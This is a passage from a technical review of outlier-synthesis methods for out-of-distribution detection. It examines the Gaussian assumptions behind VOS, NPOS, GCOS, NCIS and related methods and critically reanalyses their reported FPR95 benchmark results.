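To straighten the ring, the network has to cut it and unroll it into a band about 63 units long. The standard deviation is about 18 along the band and 0.5 across it. If NCIS took the least likely of 10,000 draws, as VOS does, about a quarter of the outliers would lie alongside the band. When the network bends the band back into a ring, these would land near radius 8 or 12, so some would fall in the hole. The rest would lie beyond the ends of the band, where the network had no training data for learning how to map points back.

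Step 1 may also obscure clusters before the data reach the network. Each image's vector starts from the same class-name vector and moves only three steps, so the vectors in a class may stay gathered around one centre even when the images look very different. A normal distribution would then fit better, but the outliers might reflect little of the variety within the class.

### Moving out from the class mean

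Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis (GCOS), the low-variance method of Karzanov and Detyniecki mentioned earlier, works as follows.

1. Set some ID data aside. At the start of each epoch (a pass through the training data), compute these images' features and fit a mean and covariance to each class.
2. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distances of the same features, and record the 95th and 99th percentiles for each class.
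3. Keep a queue of recent training features and find the directions that hold most of the variance, for example 90%. The remaining directions are the low-variance ones.
4. From the class mean $\mu$, search along a low-variance direction $v$ for the distances at which the squared Mahalanobis distance reaches the two percentiles.
5. Choose a distance $\alpha$ at random between those limits, and create the outlier $\mu+\alpha v$ or $\mu-\alpha v$.

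GCOS takes its percentiles from data, so it doesn't need the chi-squared distribution or its light tails. It still assumes that each class has a single centre and ellipsoidal contours. If the class has variance $\lambda$ in direction $v$ and the percentile is $q$, the search stops at about $\alpha=\sqrt{\lambda q}$.

This places the outliers in unusual positions. If the 128 features in the network Karzanov and Detyniecki used were normal, $q$ would be about 155 at the 95th percentile and 168 at the 99th. A GCOS outlier would then lie 12.5 to 13 standard deviations from the mean in one direction and exactly at the mean in all the others. A real member reaches the same total distance only by being slightly unusual in many directions at once.

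Yet the outlier can be close to the mean in ordinary distance. If 28 directions hold 90% of the variance and the other 100 share the rest equally, the outlier is only about 40% as far from the mean as a typical member.

GCOS can also use the average of all the low-variance directions. In the same example, the outlier would lie only about 1.25 standard deviations out in each of the 100 directions, making it much harder to separate from real features.

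The percentiles can be too low because GCOS computes them from the same features it used to fit the class covariance. With 600 features per class and 128 dimensions, normally distributed data would give a 95th percentile of about 151 for the squared Mahalanobis distance, while new class members would average about 163. The outliers would then be closer to the class mean than most new members by this measure, although they would still be extreme along their one direction.

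GCOS needs at least one low-variance direction, so the tests require an extra feature. In the two-cluster class, this feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the clusters are centred at (−4, 0) and (4, 0). It accounts for only about 6% of the variance, so GCOS moves along it and places its outliers 2.2 to 2.8 units above or below the midpoint of the gap. The ring gets a third feature with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its outliers then lie 1.2 to 1.5 units above or below the centre of the hole, about 10 units from the nearest real members.

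GCOS reaches both empty regions only by chance, and it doesn't mark the outer edge of either class. The percentiles also make the outliers seem harder to detect than they are, because they place them at the border of the class even though a ring outlier is 20 radial standard deviations from the data.

The GCOS training loss also affects the energy at the class mean. It compares the energies of real features and outliers directly, without the extra network that VOS uses. As shown earlier, the energy along a straight line can only curve downwards, and the class mean is halfway between $\mu+\alpha v$ and $\mu-\alpha v$, so its energy is at least the average of theirs. If training gives both outliers a high energy, the mean must have one too. This is useful when the mean lies in a gap or a hole, but a problem for a compact class whose real members surround the mean.

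(The published formula for this loss leaves out the minus sign of the energy score, although the accompanying text treats high values as strange. If the training code followed the formula exactly, it would make the outliers look more familiar to the usual energy score.)

### Where do the outliers fall with many features?

In one or two dimensions, NPOS and FFS can place outliers in a gap that VOS misses. With many features, the comparison partly reverses. Suppose the two-cluster class has 1,024 features, with clusters centred at ±4 along one feature and a standard deviation of 1 within each cluster in every direction. The table shows the approximate share of points between −2 and 2 along the line joining the clusters.

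| Points | Share between the clusters |
|---|---|
| Real members | 2.3% |
| NPOS, *k* = 300 | 1–2% |
| FFS with a perfect flow | 3% |
| VOS | 35% |
| GCOS | 100% |

FFS keeps its least likely draw, but the gap between clusters has little influence on which draw that is. Moving from a cluster centre to the midpoint changes the log-density by only about 7, while the other 1,023 features make it vary with a standard deviation of about 23. The least likely draw is therefore usually one that is slightly unusual in many of those other features. The same happens when NPOS ranks training points by their neighbour distances.

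A perfect density model also reproduces the gap, so it seldom draws points there. VOS puts more outliers in the gap because its normal distribution fits the class badly. GCOS puts all its outliers there, since it moves them along a different direction and leaves their position along this line at the class mean.

However, training on an outlier in the gap doesn't necessarily make the network reject the gap. With 1,024 features, a GCOS outlier lies about 33 standard deviations out in its own direction. A flexible network could reject it because of that distance alone, without learning anything about the line between the clusters.

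### Splitting a class before fitting it

When a class splits into clusters, a simpler solution is to fit a normal distribution to each cluster, which works for the two-cluster class. The k-means step of Isaac-Medina and colleagues could find the clusters. They repeat this step before every epoch because the features change.

The shared covariance fits the ring poorly. Suppose k-means cuts the ring into eight arcs. Each arc is long and thin, but the arcs point in different directions, so their shared covariance is circular, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. The least likely of 10,000 draws lies about 7 units from the centre of its arc. About a third of the outliers chosen this way would fall in the hole, which is an improvement on VOS, but about a tenth would land on the ring, among real members of other arcs. Separate covariances would avoid most of this overlap, if each arc had enough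 data to estimate one.

### Directions on a sphere

*VMF-GOS* fits each class with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, with mean direction $\mu$ and concentration $\kappa$. To create an outlier, it draws a number $\xi$ from the chi-squared range mentioned earlier and sets the cosine of the angle to the class direction to

$$t=1-\frac{\xi}{2\kappa}.$$

Finally, it picks a random direction orthogonal to $\mu$ and combines it with $\mu$ into a unit vector. Each class's outliers form a narrow band around the class's mean direction.

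The link to the chi-squared distribution relies on a normal approximation, which works only when the class is tightly clustered relative to its number of dimensions. With 128 features and $\kappa$ = 1,000, the outliers lie about 2.3 to 3.4 standard deviations beyond a typical member's cosine, close to the intended range. With $\kappa$ = 100, the distance is about six to eight standard deviations, so the outliers would be much easier to reject than intended.

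The method also uses one centre per class. If a class forms two clusters or a ring on the sphere, its mean direction may point to the empty space in the middle, and the band of outliers surrounds the class.

### Looking between classes

In *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li and Zhang (2025) look for outliers in the space between neighbouring classes. Their method, HamOS, also works with vectors of length one. It starts halfway between two class centroids and explores from there.

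In each round, HamOS gives the current point a random push, drawn from a normal distribution, and simulates how it would roll over a landscape. The landscape is lower where the average kNN distance to the two classes is larger, so the point tends to roll towards isolated places. HamOS rejects a move if the estimated ID density at the new position is much higher than at the start. Otherwise it usually accepts the move. It collects the positions from all rounds as outliers.

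HamOS uses the normal distribution only for the pushes, not to model the shape of a class. If the walk ran long enough, the kNN distances would determine where the outliers fall. Li and Zhang stop it sooner because they want outliers with varying degrees of strangeness, so the starting points, which depend on class centroids, still affect where the outliers fall. HamOS also doesn't search for gaps between clusters of the same class.

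*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) synthesises outliers without fitting a density. It moves each training feature in small steps that increase the classifier's loss, and counts the steps until the predicted class changes. It selects the features that need the fewest steps, moves them a little past the decision boundary, and uses a diffusion model to turn the results into images.

In the earlier toy case, with classes centred at (0, 0) and (8, 0), class A's closest training point to the decision boundary is (1, −1). Moving it by equal amounts in both coordinates takes it across the boundary at (2.5, −2.5). Its squared Mahalanobis distance to both classes there is 12.5, well beyond the 95% threshold of 5.99, so it is a reasonable outlier. Moving it another unit in each coordinate, to (3.5, −3.5), reduces its squared distance to class B to 8.5. Extra steps therefore take the point further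 from class A but can bring it closer to class B.

BOOD assumes that the space near a boundary between classes is empty. If two classes touch, its outliers may be real members of either one. It also can't target a gap between two clusters of the same class, because the classifier has no boundary there.

### Swapping features between two kinds of data

Some systems combine two kinds of input, such as camera images and the laser measurements of a lidar sensor. For these systems, *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces Feature Mixing, a method that creates outliers with almost no computation. It swaps *N* randomly chosen entries of the camera features with *N* randomly chosen entries of the lidar features from the same scene. The network then learns to spread its class probabilities as evenly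 as possible for the mixed features.

Feature Mixing synthesises outliers by swapping $N$ entries between the camera and lidar feature vectors. The swap moves the combined feature vector by at most $\sqrt{2N}\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest difference between any camera entry and any lidar entry. For example, with 50 swapped entries and a $\delta$ of 2, the limit is 20. Feature Mixing needs no class mean, covariance or neighbour search, so it has no fitted model that could fail when classes are clustered or curved.

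Liu and colleagues also state a theorem that the mixed vectors lie in regions where real features are unlikely. The theorem can't hold for every distribution. If all the camera and lidar entries were independent draws from the same normal distribution, swapping some of them would produce another ordinary vector. The method therefore depends on the two sensors' features differing in their distributions or in how they vary together. That seems likely for separate camera and lidar networks, but it is an assumption about the data.

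## How much of the reported gain comes from dropping the assumption?

Dropping the Gaussian assumption probably accounts for only a small part of the reported gain on most benchmarks. When researchers kept the training loss fixed and replaced Gaussian outliers with another kind, FPR95 usually changed by less than ten points, and in some tests it rose. Changing the loss, the detection score or the way images are resized often had a larger effect.

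### VOS and NPOS on ImageNet-100

Tao and colleagues report an FPR95 of 5.8% for NPOS and 19.2% for VOS on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. They fine-tuned the last layers of CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions, for both methods. Their OOD images came from iNaturalist (plants), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures.

NPOS differs from VOS in its classification loss as well as its outliers. VOS uses cross-entropy, while NPOS uses a loss that pushes an image's features toward the direction of the CLIP text vector for its class, so the features of a class gather around one direction. To separate the effects of the two changes, Tao and colleagues also trained VOS+, which is VOS with the direction-based loss, and a version of NPOS with cross-entropy.

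| Classification loss | Gaussian outliers | NPOS outliers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 19.2% | 17.9% | 1.2 points |
| Direction-based | 15.1% | 5.8% | 9.3 points |

Changing only the outliers lowers VOS's FPR95 by 1.2 points, and changing only the loss lowers it by 4.1. Changing both lowers it by 13.4 points, so 8.1 points of the gain appear only when the two are combined. Tao and colleagues attribute this to NPOS's nearest-neighbour density estimate, which they say works better when the classes are compact. That is plausible, but they did not measure the shape of the features under either loss, so the comparison can't show whether a poor Gaussian fit limited VOS's performance.

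With cross-entropy, neither kind of outlier seems to have helped much. The same CLIP network, fine-tuned without outliers, had an FPR95 of 19.3% with the energy score and 17.9% with kNN distance, almost identical to the figures for VOS and NPOS.

The case for NPOS's outliers therefore depends on the results with the direction-based loss, but the table doesn't show how that loss performs without outliers. Tao and colleagues found that detection got worse when they gave the outlier loss a very small weight, so the outliers contribute something.

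Different scoring methods also weaken the comparison. VOS scores test images by their energy, passed through a small network, while NPOS uses the highest class probability, computed from the similarities to the text vectors. On the network fine-tuned without outliers, replacing the highest class probability with kNN distance lowered FPR95 from 41.9% to 17.9%, a larger change than any in the table. VOS+ uses the same losses as NPOS and differs only in its outliers, so the 9.3-point gap between them is the fairer estimate of what NPOS's sampling adds.

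Tao and colleagues also give one figure per method, with no measure of how much it varies between training runs. (The published results for VOS contain a mistake too. They list the same FPR95 and AUROC for SUN and Places, but those figures don't produce the stated averages. An average of 19.2% would require about 25.3% on one of the two, instead of the printed 29.5%.)

### A smaller gap on the full ImageNet

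With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the gap between VOS+ and NPOS shrank to 3.4 points.

| OOD images | VOS+ | NPOS |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 29.0% | 16.6% |
| SUN | 36.9% | 43.8% |
| Places | 38.4% | 45.3% |
| Textures | 61.0% | 46.1% |
| Average | 41.3% | 37.9% |

Gaussian outliers did better on both collections of scenes, and the average AUROC was 91.2% for both methods. Without Textures, the average FPR95 would be 34.8% for VOS+ and 35.2% for NPOS, so NPOS's remaining advantage depends on the choice of test sets. With Textures included, kNN distance without outliers had an average FPR95 of 42.2%, less than one percentage point worse than VOS+.

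### Do other networks show the same advantage?

The table collects average FPR95 for VOS and NPOS from three papers. The energy score comes from a network trained without outliers.

| ID data | Network | Reported by | Energy | VOS | NPOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | ResNet-101 | Tao and colleagues | 70.1% | 57.0% | 31.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | ResNet-34 | Doorenbos and colleagues | 48.7% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
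| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | Tao and colleagues | 78.0% | 68.2% | 40.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | Doorenbos and colleagues | 80.2% | 74.0% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | Regmi, in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* | 54.8% | 53.3% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Tao and colleagues | 38.0% | 27.9% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Regmi | 38.8% | 38.1% | 22.7% |

NPOS has a lower average than VOS in every comparison, but the gap ranges from 1.2 to 27.4 points. All of these comparisons change the classification loss as well as the outliers. Training time may also confound the results of Tao and colleagues, who trained NPOS for 500 passes through the data but trained the networks used with the energy score for 100.

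NPOS's lead over VOS on ImageNet-100 with a ResNet-34 comes entirely from Textures, where its FPR95 was 9.0% and VOS's was 66.1%. On the other three test sets, VOS's FPR95 was lower by an average of 12 points. kNN distance reached 12.9% on Textures without using any synthetic outliers, so a low FPR95 on that test set doesn't require good synthetic outliers.

Doorenbos and colleagues copied their VOS and NPOS figures from the Dream-OOD paper. Du helped to write that paper as well as those on VOS and NPOS, so only Regmi's figures come from outside this group. (The CIFAR-100 figures also disagree about one test set, Places365, where VOS has an FPR95 of 30.0% in one paper and 84.6% in the other. The energy score shows a similar jump, so one paper may have mislabelled a column.)

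### An outside test on six benchmarks

Regmi retrained many detectors in 2026, closely following the procedures of OpenOOD, a project that standardises how researchers train and test OOD detectors. The tests cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and four harder tasks. Two of the harder tasks use unfamiliar models of aircraft or cars as OOD data. The other two, Waterbirds and CelebA, use OOD images that share misleading cues with the training data, such as a watery background without a waterbird.

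The results include CIDER, a method that gathers each class around a direction, as NPOS does, but uses no outliers. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much outliers help when added to this kind of training loss.

| ID data | Energy, no outliers | VOS | CIDER, no outliers | NPOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 51.2% | 57.3% | 89.0% | 68.7% |
| Cars | 59.4% | 63.2% | 89.0% | 89.1% |
| Waterbirds | 59.2% | 57.7% | 49.3% | 42.9% |
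| CelebA | 55.2% | 54.7% | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.8% | 53.3% | 61.7% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 38.1% | 20.2% | 22.7% |
| Average | 53.1% | 54.0% | 59.9% | 55.0% |

On average, VOS and NPOS are about equal, and neither beats the energy score of a network trained without outliers. VOS improves on that score by at most 1.5 points and is worse on aircraft and cars. The standard deviation of VOS's results between runs was one to four points, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

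NPOS beats VOS by 15.4 points on CIFAR-10, but CIDER beats VOS by 17.9. The direction-based loss they share could therefore explain all of NPOS's advantage there. NPOS does better than CIDER on aircraft, Waterbirds and CIFAR-100, which suggests that its outliers sometimes help, although the aircraft and Waterbirds results varied widely between runs. On cars, NPOS and CIDER both fail, with AUROCs of 56% and 54%. The loss is more likely to be the cause than the outliers, perhaps because it works poorly with the small training batches of 32 images.

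Regmi's ImageNet-100 results also show a larger gain from changing the loss than from adding Gaussian outliers. With a ResNet-34 and three OOD collections, FPR95 was 47.0% for the energy score, 41.0% for VOS, which uses Gaussian outliers, and 31.0% for CIDER, which uses a different loss and no outliers.

These tests are independent of the VOS and NPOS teams, but they aren't neutral, since Regmi ran them to introduce a competing method called ASCOOD. A baseline might also do better with settings chosen for each dataset.

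### How much does a curved model add?

The resizing method is a further confounder for NCIS and Dream-OOD, which turn their outliers into images with Stable Diffusion. These images are much larger than CIFAR-100's 32-by-32 images, so they have to be shrunk. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps individual pixels and leaves jagged edges, while bilinear resizing averages neighbouring pixels and gives a smoother result.

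Doorenbos and colleagues started with Dream-OOD's image vectors and NPOS's sampling rule, then changed one component at a time. They trained with 6,400 outliers and averaged FPR95 over five OOD datasets.

| Change | FPR95 before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour to bilinear resizing | 48.8% | 33.5% | 15.3 points |
| NPOS sampling to a linear Gaussian model | 33.5% | 29.5% | 4.0 points |
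| Dream-OOD vectors to NCIS vectors | 29.5% | 20.2% | 9.3 points |
| Linear to curved model | 20.2% | 18.6% | 1.6 points |
| Bilinear resizing to a random mix of both kinds | 18.6% | 12.8% | 5.8 points |

Resizing accounts for 21.1 of the 36 points, or 59% of the improvement. The curved model accounts for 1.6 points, or about 4%. That gain is not much larger than the variation between NCIS's full training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

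With the same image vectors, resizing and classifier, replacing NPOS's sampling with a Gaussian model lowered FPR95 by 4.0 points, so dropping the Gaussian assumption can make detection worse. The linear model also selects directions in which each class varies little, which may have helped, so the result doesn't show that the vectors were normally distributed.

Doorenbos and colleagues found that detection got worse when they resized the training outliers and the test images differently. They conclude that OOD detectors rely more on low-level image statistics than on what an image shows. A network trained on jagged outliers and smooth real images can separate them by their edges, without learning anything about unfamiliar objects. The outliers would then seem useful and well placed only if the test images had similar edges.

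The curved model might have contributed more or less if it had come before the change in resizing. The sequence of changes also doesn't include a test of NPOS's sampling with NCIS's vectors.

### GCOS on small datasets

Karzanov and Detyniecki compared GCOS with VOS on four datasets where the OOD images closely resemble the training data. Colored MNIST gives each handwritten digit a fixed colour, and its OOD images swap the colours. The OOD images show breeds absent from the training data in Stanford Dogs, defective industrial products in MVTec, and other eye diseases in Retinopathy.

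The table also includes a test from the appendix that combines GCOS's outliers with VOS's loss. Comparing its results with those of VOS separates the effect of the outliers from the effect of GCOS's own loss.

| ID data | No outliers | VOS | GCOS outliers, VOS loss | Full GCOS | Full GCOS, mean of five runs | NCIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 32.5% | 18.5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 23.5% | 24.5% |
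| Stanford Dogs | 80.0% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 10.0% |
| MVTec | 27.7% | 70.8% | 33.9% | 23.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Retinopathy | 81.5% | 80.0% | 71.0% | 73.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Gaussian outliers cut FPR95 from 80% to 5% on Stanford Dogs but raised it from 27.7% to 70.8% on MVTec. With the same loss, GCOS's outliers did better than Gaussian ones on three datasets and worse on Colored MNIST. GCOS's large advantage on Colored MNIST, 1.0% against 18.5%, therefore came from its loss or from chance variation between runs.

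The datasets are small. Stanford Dogs has 1,394 training images and 100 ID test images, and MVTec has 1,319 and 326. The OOD sets contain 856 images of dogs and 635 of defective products, but the percentages for VOS, NCIS and full GCOS are multiples of 1/20 on Stanford Dogs and 1/65 on MVTec. This suggests that Karzanov and Detyniecki tested these methods on only 20 OOD images of dogs and 65 of defective products. If so, VOS reduced the number of wrongly accepted dog images from 16 to 1 but increased the number of wrongly accepted product images from 18 to 46.

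Even with so few images, sampling error is unlikely to explain either change. For dogs, the 95% confidence intervals are about 58–92% without outliers and 1–24% with VOS. For products, they are about 18–40% without outliers and 59–80% with VOS. But these intervals don't account for differences between training runs, which can be large. On Stanford Dogs, full GCOS had an FPR95 of 0% in the main comparison but averaged 24% over five runs. On MVTec, the average was lower than the main result, at 3.1% compared with 23.1%.

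NCIS had the best MVTec result in the main comparison, and GCOS matches it only when averaged over five runs. Using the five-run averages for all four datasets lowers GCOS's mean AUROC from 93.5% to 91.4%, slightly below NCIS's 92.0%. The paper doesn't report five-run averages for VOS or NCIS, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain.

The comparison with simpler scores is even weaker. On Stanford Dogs, the largest class score had an AUROC of 58.4%, while the energy score without outliers had 88.4%. These two scores can differ by at most the log of the number of classes, so they should rank inputs almost identically on the same network and images. The percentages for several of the simpler scores also match counts out of the full sets of 856 and 635 OOD images, so they probably came from a different test.

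GCOS's advantage disappears on the more common CIFAR benchmarks. The table gives FPR95 averaged over four OOD collections.

| Outliers and loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian outliers, VOS loss | 36.0% | 67.5% |
| GCOS outliers, VOS loss | 41.6% | 67.3% |
| GCOS outliers, GCOS loss | 43.3% | 72.5% |

Judging by the percentages, this sample also appears small, at about 200 images per OOD collection. But the results show no sign that moving away from Gaussian outliers helped. When CIFAR-100 supplied near-OOD images for a CIFAR-10 classifier, FPR95 was 49.0% with VOS and 72.5% with full GCOS, although GCOS is meant for near-OOD detection.

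The object detection results are mixed. With PASCAL VOC as ID data, GCOS had a higher FPR95 than VOS on both OOD collections, COCO (51.3% against 47.5%) and OpenImages (60.7% against 51.3%). Its AUROC was about one point lower on COCO and about one point higher on OpenImages.

### Did non-Gaussian features cause the failure on MVTec?

The available evidence isn't enough to determine how much of the reported gain comes from dropping the Gaussian assumption. Karzanov and Detyniecki didn't test whether the MVTec features were normally distributed, and their UMAP plot isn't enough to tell.

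GCOS's outliers removed most of the harm, lowering FPR95 from 70.8% to 33.9% with the same loss. If the two training runs are representative, this suggests that where the outliers were placed mattered. But GCOS, like VOS, gives each class a single centre and ellipsoidal contours, so its improvement over VOS can't show that the MVTec classes were curved or divided into clusters.

Unequal spread across classes could plausibly explain the gain instead. The network has 128 features, so a VOS outlier lies about 24% farther from the class mean than a typical draw. If a product's standard deviation were more than 24% larger than the pooled one in every direction, most of its samples would lie beyond its own outliers, even if its features were perfectly normal. GCOS avoids much of this problem by setting the distance separately for each class.

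Rippel and colleagues also tested photographs from the MVTec collection. They fitted a normal distribution to a pretrained network's features, and it ranked good and defective products well, which shows that a Gaussian model can work well for these photographs. The features in the GCOS experiment may have had a different shape, however, because Rippel and colleagues used a different network and fitted each product separately.

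A better test would start by measuring the tails and spread of each MVTec class. Researchers could then give VOS a separate scale for each class, which would correct the unequal spread but keep the normal distribution. If that removed the harm, the shared covariance would be the likely cause. If it didn't, they could try a mixture with several centres. Each version would need several training runs, since GCOS's MVTec result differed by 20 points between the main comparison and the five-run average.

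### Does it matter where the outliers go?

The choice of outliers clearly matters in some experiments. Regmi's method makes outlier images by altering the pixels that most affect the score of the correct class. It computes the gradient $G$ of that score with respect to the image $x$, and creates the outlier $x+\alpha G$, where $\alpha$ is large enough to spoil the object. The change also raises the class score, so the network confidently assigns the damaged image to that class until it is trained not to.

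Reversing the sign gives $x-\alpha G$, which alters the same pixels but lowers the class score, making the outlier easier to recognise. On cars, FPR95 was 40.8% with the gradient added and 60.2% with it subtracted. On aircraft, FPR95 differed by only 2.2 points, less than the variation between runs, but AUROC was 6.1 points higher with addition. The direction of the change can therefore matter even when the outliers are equally far from the original images. Neither version uses a density model, so this comparison does not directly test the Gaussian assumption.

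Distance matters in NCIS as well. Doorenbos and colleagues found that outliers closer to the training data generally gave better detection, until they became too similar to it. More outliers also helped, so a fair comparison of two methods should use the same number for each.

NPOS was less sensitive to the noise variance when Tao and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 10. Changes at moderate values had little effect, but very large values made detection worse. They attribute this decline to outliers overlapping with real data. But in 512 dimensions, that range of variances moves an outlier by about 2 to 72 units. Random steps at the long end would seldom end near real features, so the outliers may have become too easy to recognise.

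Varying *k*, the number of neighbours, from 100 to 500 also had little effect. In the earlier two-cluster example, NPOS reached the gap between the clusters only when *k* was small. If many ImageNet-100 classes had such gaps and unknown objects often fell into them, *k* should have mattered more.

The GCOS appendix tests the shared-covariance assumption more directly. Karzanov and Detyniecki estimated the low-variance directions from either a covariance shared by all classes or a separate covariance for each class. The choice had little effect unless they used very few directions. This test covers only the directions, because both versions set the distances separately for each class.

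Li and Zhang object to Gaussian sampling for a different reason. They argue that its outliers stay concentrated around the mean and spread evenly in every direction, whereas HamOS follows a gradient towards more informative regions. The claim about the mean is misleading in high dimensions, where nearly all samples lie in a thin shell far from it. Their point about direction is stronger, but it would apply even if the features were normally distributed. A method could measure density with an accurate Gaussian model and still search for outliers in more useful places.

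Regmi's tests also show that the loss can easily hide the effect of the outliers. They compare two losses. One separates the energies of real images and outliers, as in VOS, and the other trains the network to give an outlier the same probability for every class. The tests also compare unscaled features with features standardised by subtracting each vector's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives all vectors the same length.

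All the versions below make outliers by adding the gradient. "Near" means unfamiliar aircraft or cars, and "far" means unrelated images.

| Loss | Features | Aircraft, near | Aircraft, far | Cars, near | Cars, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Unscaled | 72.6% | 3.2% | 54.2% | 7.0% |
| Energy | Standardised | 58.7% | 84.6% | 58.8% | 3.1% |
| Equal probabilities | Unscaled | 55.2% | 6.8% | 54.9% | 14.3% |
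| Equal probabilities | Standardised | 47.9% | 0.6% | 40.8% | 4.3% |

With the energy loss, standardising the features raised FPR95 on far-OOD images from 3.2% to 84.6% for the aircraft network but lowered it from 7.0% to 3.1% for the car network. With the equal-probability loss, standardising lowered every figure. The same method of making outliers can therefore look excellent or nearly useless depending on the loss and the scaling of the features. NPOS differs from VOS in its loss as well as its outliers, so its reported gain may not come entirely from dropping the Gaussian assumption.
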